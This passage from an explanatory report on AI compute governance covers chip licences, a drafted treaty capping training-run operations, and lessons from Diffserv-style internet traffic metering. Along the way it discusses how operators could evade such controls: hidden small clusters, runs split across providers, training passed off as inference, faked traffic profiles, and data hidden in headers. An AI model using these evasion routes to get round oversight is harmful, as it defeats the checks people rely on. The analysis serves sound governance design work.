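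The cost is uncertain because nobody has built these systems at scale. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political backing. For 100,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, those increases range from roughly $30 million to $600 million. They reflect what developers might tolerate, not what the hardware would cost. False alarms could be more expensive than the processors, since a single faulty check could interrupt a run on thousands of chips.

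The political objection is that whoever controls the licences can shut down other people's computers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as the main benefit, a "controllable pause button" that would let governments or an international body halt AI development even after companies have installed the chips. A government could use the same power against a foreign rival or a domestic critic. As safeguards, Petrie and Aarne propose open designs that anyone can inspect for back doors and a requirement that several named parties approve any rule change.

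If both countries must sign, either can keep the chips running by refusing to approve a shutdown, or stop them by refusing to approve a licence renewal, depending on which decision needs the signatures. Rivals would probably find joint renewal much harder to accept, because an unrelated dispute could shut down their datacentres. If each country could renew its own licences, the system would protect against thieves and smugglers but not against that country's government.

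### How the parts fit into one agreement

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that combines most of these controls. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until this can be done safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think it would otherwise pose a serious risk of human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff.

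The draft divides training runs by their total operations:

| Total operations | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 2 years |

The draft combines these thresholds with registration above 16 H100-equivalents because a cluster just small enough to escape registration could reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years to reach the ban. These times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. Existing models have a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training, because many already exceed 10²⁴ and have public weights.

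Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and bring them into declared sites. Big datacentres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would give inspectors supervised access to its code and data, and estimate how many operations the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only training methods on an approved list.

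Most of the chips would presumably keep running existing models, where bandwidth limits would be useful. The draft lets the technical staff restrict the links between chips, their speed and their number formats to make it harder to pass off training as inference. The staff could combine these limits with cameras, power readings and reruns. If these measures together gave too little assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Whether a chatbot service stays open in the treaty's first years could therefore depend on a workable bandwidth limit.

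Scher and colleagues expect secure hardware controls to take two to five years to develop, and want inspectors to have continuous physical access in the meantime. The draft includes remote deactivation, which the United States and China would control jointly. It does not include expiring licences, according to the comparison of eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*.

### The case against the agreement

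Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 38 times as many operations as the draft's ban would allow. Of the four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that set a ban by total operations, the draft has the lowest threshold. One of the others sets it at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but they accept that the world would give up some useful AI and that the United States would lose its technological lead.

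A low threshold is also harder to enforce, because smaller clusters can break it. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably spot sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Yet 1,000 H100s at 34% utilisation could reach 10²⁴ operations in 34 days. Registration would start at 16 H100s, and the sites that satellites reliably find are more than 600 times larger. If an operator actively hid its site, even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go unnoticed. The paper finds better prospects for declared sites, where inspectors can always cut the power as a last resort.

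Scher and colleagues concede that clusters below about 100 chips may be difficult to find. They would rely on sales records, whistleblowers, police and intelligence agencies, and on tracking new chips from the factory. These methods are reasonable for companies in a country that wants to comply, but much weaker against a government that hides chips from its own inspectors. A treaty between rivals has to cover such governments.

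Better training methods would also weaken the limits, as they do any fixed threshold. The draft cites a threefold saving in operations each year. At that rate, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations four years from now could match one of 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods, including methods designed to work outside monitored sites. Governments would have to track perhaps tens of thousands of researchers and forbid them to publish some of their work.

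Critics worry that this could enable authoritarian abuse, and Scher and colleagues agree that governments could misuse such powers. They answer that a race to superintelligence could leave control of it with as few as one to ten people, which would be worse. That answer persuades only readers who already think superintelligence is near and dangerous. Other readers will probably find the research ban the hardest part of the plan to accept, but without it the numerical limits would have to be lowered constantly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures.

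The draft mainly controls training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Scher and colleagues also warn that waiting would make this judgement harder to rely on. If a model can do useful AI research, its results leave the pod as text and code, which the bandwidth limit is designed to let through.

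## How compute metering differs from internet traffic management

Internet operators have long metered, classified, marked and policed traffic at the edges of their networks. Compute providers could copy some of these methods, but others depend on features of packets that computing workloads lack.

The best-known design is Differentiated Services, or Diffserv, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in December 1998. It treats some packets better than others when a link is busy. This is useful because a short delay disrupts a phone call, for example, more than a file download.

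### Marks in the packet header

Nichols, Blake and colleagues (1998), in *Definition of the Differentiated Services Field (DS Field)*, set aside eight bits in every packet's header. Six of them hold the mark, a number from 0 to 63 that determines how routers forward the packet. Engineers later assigned the other two, which were unused at the time, to congestion signals. Packets that no agreement covers normally get the default treatment, in which the network delivers as many as it can, as soon as it can.

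Blake, Black and colleagues (1998), in *An Architecture for Differentiated Services*, divide an operator's routers into two groups. Boundary routers connect the network to customers and other networks, and interior routers connect only to routers of the same network. A boundary router does the complicated work, in up to four steps:

1. A classifier sorts packets by their headers, for instance by the sender's and receiver's addresses, or by the mark they already carry.
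2. A meter compares each class of traffic with a profile that the operator and customer have agreed, such as an average rate and a maximum burst.
3. A marker writes the six-bit mark.
4. A shaper delays packets that exceed the profile until they fit, or a dropper discards them. Blake and colleagues call only the discarding "policing", a narrower meaning than the word has for compute.

In Diffserv, an interior router reads the mark on each packet and applies the matching treatment, without having to identify whose packet it is. It can look up the treatment in a table of 64 entries. In Integrated Services, an older approach, every router along a path stored an entry for each reservation, and a fast link could have a very large number of them. Lookups have to be fast because a 100-gigabit link carries up to 8 million full-size packets a second, which leaves about 120 nanoseconds for each.

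### A burst through two token buckets

Operators often express a profile as a token bucket, a counter that fills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each byte the customer sends uses one token. The customer can therefore send a short burst after a quiet period but can't exceed the average rate for long.

Heinanen and Guerin (1999), in *A Single Rate Three Color Marker*, use two buckets to sort packets into green, yellow and red. Both buckets start full. New tokens go into the first bucket until it is full, and then into the second. When a packet arrives, the router applies these rules:

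- If the first bucket has enough tokens for the whole packet, the packet is green and the router takes the tokens from that bucket.
- If only the second bucket has enough, the packet is yellow and the router takes the tokens from there.
- If neither has enough, the packet is red and the router takes no tokens.

Suppose the first bucket holds 10,000 tokens and the second 20,000, and new tokens arrive at 125,000 a second, equivalent to one megabit a second. The customer sends twenty 1,500-byte packets over a gigabit line. The burst lasts a quarter of a millisecond, so only about 30 new tokens arrive during it, too few to change the result.

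| Packets | Left in the first bucket | Left in the second bucket | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10,000 − 9,000 = 1,000 | 20,000 | Green |
| 7 to 19 | 1,000 | 20,000 − 19,500 = 500 | Yellow |
| 20 | 1,000 | 500 | Red |

The operator decides how routers treat each colour. In Heinanen and Guerin's example, routers discard red packets, forward yellow ones as ordinary traffic and forward green ones with a low chance of loss. If the customer then sends nothing, the first bucket refills in 72 milliseconds and the second in another 156.

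This calculation uses "colour-blind" mode, in which the router ignores any colour a packet already has. In "colour-aware" mode, the router takes earlier colours into account, which lets senders rank their own packets. A packet that arrives green goes through the usual test. One that arrives yellow can use only the second bucket, and one that arrives red stays red.

Suppose the sender colours the first ten packets of the same burst yellow and the last ten green. The yellow packets take 15,000 tokens from the second bucket and leave 5,000. Of the ten green packets, six stay green, three turn yellow and the last turns red. The totals are still six green, 13 yellow and one red, but all the green packets now come from the second half of the burst. The sender can choose which packets get the best treatment, but it can't increase their number. If it coloured all twenty green, the result would be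 the same as in colour-blind mode.

### Marks from outside the network

Senders can write any value into the six bits. A customer could mark a download as a phone call to get better service, or send so many high-priority packets that other customers' calls fail. Blake and colleagues therefore want boundary routers to assume that incoming traffic may break the agreement. If a packet carries a mark that its sender isn't entitled to, the router must discard the packet or replace the mark. An operator can reset all traffic from networks it has no agreement with to the default mark.

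Two operators can also agree that the sending network will do the checking. The receiving operator may still repeat some checks, and if one fails, it should log the time, the source and destination addresses, and the mark. Interior routers don't have to check marks, so one unguarded entrance can undermine the whole network. Blake and colleagues therefore advise operators to treat any internal link they can't secure as part of the boundary.

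### Senders that declare their own behaviour

A newer design called L4S depends much more on senders' honesty. *Low Latency, Low Loss, and Scalable Throughput (L4S) Internet Service*, by Briscoe, De Schepper and colleagues, attributes most queues to senders that keep speeding up until the link is full. L4S senders slow down slightly at the first sign of a queue, so their packets should wait less than a millisecond on average. In the simplest version, the router keeps one queue for these packets and another for ordinary traffic. The two queues share the link's capacity, and each connection gets roughly the same speed whichever queue it uses.

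Senders identify L4S packets with the two bits that Diffserv left unused. De Schepper and Briscoe's *The Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Protocol for Low Latency, Low Loss* defines this mark as the sender's claim that its behaviour meets the L4S requirements. An operator may send a customer's L4S packets to the ordinary queue, but it must not change their mark to an ordinary one, because a network further along may still use the L4S mark. Under Diffserv, by contrast, operators may rewrite marks at their boundaries as they see fit.

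One badly behaved sender can delay everyone else in the low-latency queue. Cable broadband has an optional safeguard, queue protection, which Briscoe and White (2026), in *The DOCSIS Queue Protection Algorithm to Preserve Low Latency*, explain in detail. The equipment keeps a score for each flow, usually the packets travelling between the same two programs. Each packet raises its flow's score by

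(packet size × congestion level) / 524,288 bytes per second.

With the default settings on a fast link, the congestion level is 0 while the queue's delay is under about half a millisecond and rises to 1 at one millisecond. The score is an amount of time, and it runs down as time passes. Once the delay exceeds one millisecond, the equipment moves an arriving packet to the ordinary queue if

delay × score > 4, with both in milliseconds.

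A 1,500-byte packet then adds 2.9 milliseconds to its flow's score. If the delay is just over one millisecond, the first packet of a new flow stays in the fast queue, but a second one right behind it brings the score to 5.7 milliseconds and has to move out. At a delay of two milliseconds, even the first would have to move. A 200-byte voice packet adds only 0.4 milliseconds, so it could stay until the delay passed 10 milliseconds.

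A flow's score rises only while there is a queue, however fast the flow is. Briscoe and White give the example of a steady flow that takes 80% of a link's capacity while another sends bursts at 45%. Between bursts, neither flow's score rises. During a burst, the link is overloaded by 25%, and the steady flow is responsible for 64% of the congestion and the bursty flow for 36%.

The penalty is deliberately mild. A packet moved to the ordinary queue usually arrives later, and perhaps out of order. Senders therefore have a slight incentive to mark their traffic correctly, and a flow penalised by mistake suffers little damage.

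White, Fossati and Geib, in *A Non-Queue-Building Per-Hop Behavior (NQB PHB) for Differentiated Services*, apply a similar approach to voice calls, online games and other low-rate traffic. A sender may use the NQB mark if it sends smoothly and at no more than about 1% of a typical connection's capacity, currently around 500 kilobits a second. They point out that a network can verify this behaviour, whereas a sender using a conventional priority mark is only asking for better treatment. The low-rate queue is short and offers no extra capacity, so a large download would gain little by using it and might lose packets.

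### Where compute is different

None of these specifications covers AI compute, so the comparisons with compute below are the author's own. The earlier example of a customer who rents 1,000 H100s and declares that they will serve a chatbot also applies here.

A packet carries its mark through the network, and every router on the way can act on that mark, whereas a workload's label is only an entry in the provider's database. Changing the entry from "inference" to "training" does not affect the job until somebody acts on the change. A chip that needed a signed licence to run would be closer to a router, since it would first read a message from outside, but the licence would not distinguish training from inference.

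The most important difference is that a network operator doesn't need to check whether a mark is true. If a customer marks a backup as a phone call but stays within the agreed rate, it uses priority capacity that it has paid for and the operator has planned for. A regulator who wants to know about training can't rely on a limit like this. A customer that secretly trains a model on its 1,000 chips uses the same hardware for the same hours as one running a chatbot, and its bill is correct. To tell them apart, the provider has to use a classifier and accept its errors.

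The US rule of November 2026 on remote access mostly avoids relying on truthful labels by limiting capacity, as Diffserv does. Only its exemption for recommender systems depends on the work being labelled truthfully.

An L4S mark describes behaviour that a network can check, but this approach would be hard to apply to AI compute. A router can measure the queue, which is the harm itself, while it is happening. Any harm from a secretly trained model may come months later, and power readings or chip counters are only indirect signs that training took place. A download that behaved exactly like a phone call would harm nobody, but a training run that produced exactly the same readings as a chatbot would still break a ban on training.

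In the token-bucket example, both buckets are full again a quarter of a second after the burst, and the burst no longer affects how the router handles the customer's traffic. A legal total for a training run doesn't reset, because operations from January still count in December. A rate limit therefore can't enforce a total unless something also limits the duration. The customer's 1,000 chips are slow by the standards of frontier training, but at 34% utilisation they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about nine years. Seferis and Fist's speed limit for detecting split training runs relies on the assumption that no developer would spend several years on one frontier model.

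The closest equivalent of a token bucket is an expiring chip licence with a work allowance. A router adds tokens automatically, but a regulator would decide whether to renew each licence. There is also time to ask for evidence before acting, since a provider could spend a week investigating a 90-day run and still stop it before most of the work is done.

A mistaken intervention usually does much less harm in internet traffic management than in compute metering. When a router drops a packet, the sender usually detects the loss and resends the packet within a fraction of a second. Many senders also use occasional losses as a signal to slow down. Operators can therefore let routers drop packets without human review. If a provider stopped a run on 38,000 chips for a day to investigate a flag, 912,000 chip-hours would go unused, about 1% of a 90-day run. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could raise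 dozens of false flags a day on an honest user's chip. That might be tolerable if each flag only delayed a packet, but it would be ruinous if each one stopped a job.

A Diffserv network also has a definite edge. It normally belongs to one operator, and all traffic enters through that operator's boundary routers. Each operator only needs to protect its own links, so nobody has to add up what a sender transmits through other networks. A regulator, by contrast, cares about a developer's total compute, even when the developer splits it among several providers. Internet operators have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Briscoe and colleagues note that an attacker can evade a per-flow limit by dividing its traffic among more flows, and that operators therefore don't usually rely on such limits for security.

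White and colleagues warn that a check at the edge of a network can be too lenient and too strict at the same time. If each flow may use 1% of a link, more than 100 flows could still meet on one link inside the network and overload it. The same limit would also restrict flows on links with spare capacity. They prefer to check at the link where the queue forms. Limits at each compute provider have the same weakness, because ten permitted rentals can be parts of one large run, while a single rental above the limit may be harmless. But the parts of a run don't have to pass through a shared link where they could be checked together. The nearest equivalent is the traffic between sites that combine their updates, and developers can make those exchanges infrequent.

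The comparison is weakest when a developer owns its datacentre, because this is like a network customer configuring the boundary router. A verifier can adapt Blake and colleagues' advice on links that an operator can't secure by treating all readings from the developer's software as unchecked claims.

### What carries over

Compute providers can divide the work as Diffserv does, with the complicated tasks done at the edge and the interior kept simple. Heim and colleagues' scheme for cloud providers already has roughly this form. Diffserv keeps interior routers simple because they have so little time for each packet, whereas inspectors would rather stay out of a cluster because its internal traffic is enormous and contains many secrets. They may sometimes have to look inside anyway, since the clearest signs of training appear at the chip.

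A provider could also ask customers to agree to a usage profile that gives more detail than the word "chatbot", such as the number of chips, the hours of use, the expected daily pattern and a range for outgoing traffic. If a customer had 1,000 chips, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, and sent each token in a 200-byte message, it would send 200 megabytes a second at full load. It might agree to a range of 20 to 200 megabytes a second, with the lowest traffic at night. The provider could check this with an ordinary network meter, and both sides could see any departure from the range, whereas a classifier gives only a probability. A customer that trained in secret would have to generate convincing false traffic for months to match its profile. This is possible, so a match would support the customer's declaration without proving it.

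Colour-aware marking also suggests which declarations to check. A router accepts a sender's yellow mark without checking it, because a sender gains nothing by lowering its own packet's priority. Seferis and Fist's rule of accepting any declaration of training makes sense for much the same reason, since declaring training brings a customer more scrutiny. Inspectors can then spend their time on customers who could gain from a false declaration.

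Perhaps the most useful lesson is that there are several possible responses to a mismatch. Blake and colleagues list four things a router can do with packets that exceed the profile, and each has a rough equivalent for compute:

| What a router does with excess packets | What a compute provider could do | How the effect differs |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards them and makes a record | Let the job run and log the mismatch | Hardly at all |
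| Gives them a lower mark | Change the entry from "inference" to "unverified" | The chips run the job exactly as before |
| Delays them | Slow the job or withhold extra chips | The job may still reach the same total |
| Discards them | Stop the job | Restarting costs far more than resending a packet |

The first two responses can be automated because mistakes do little harm. An "unverified" entry could lead to a phone call and closer monitoring, which would give customers a mild incentive to declare their work accurately, much as queue protection does for senders. Slowing a job gives the provider time to investigate, but a run of 10²⁶ operations slowed to half speed still completes all of them in twice the time. Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips is more effective, since a tight enough limit could stretch a large training run over decades. A person should normally decide whether to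 stop a job, because none of the classifiers described earlier is reliable enough to justify stopping one automatically.

The proposed gateway device records hashes of the traffic as evidence and cleans packet headers so that nobody can hide data in them. Like a Diffserv router, it sits at the network's edge and rewrites headers, but it gives no packet priority over another. Blake and colleagues recognised in 1998 that the Diffserv mark could carry hidden messages, and suggested setting it to a single value on all sensitive traffic leaving a high-security network.
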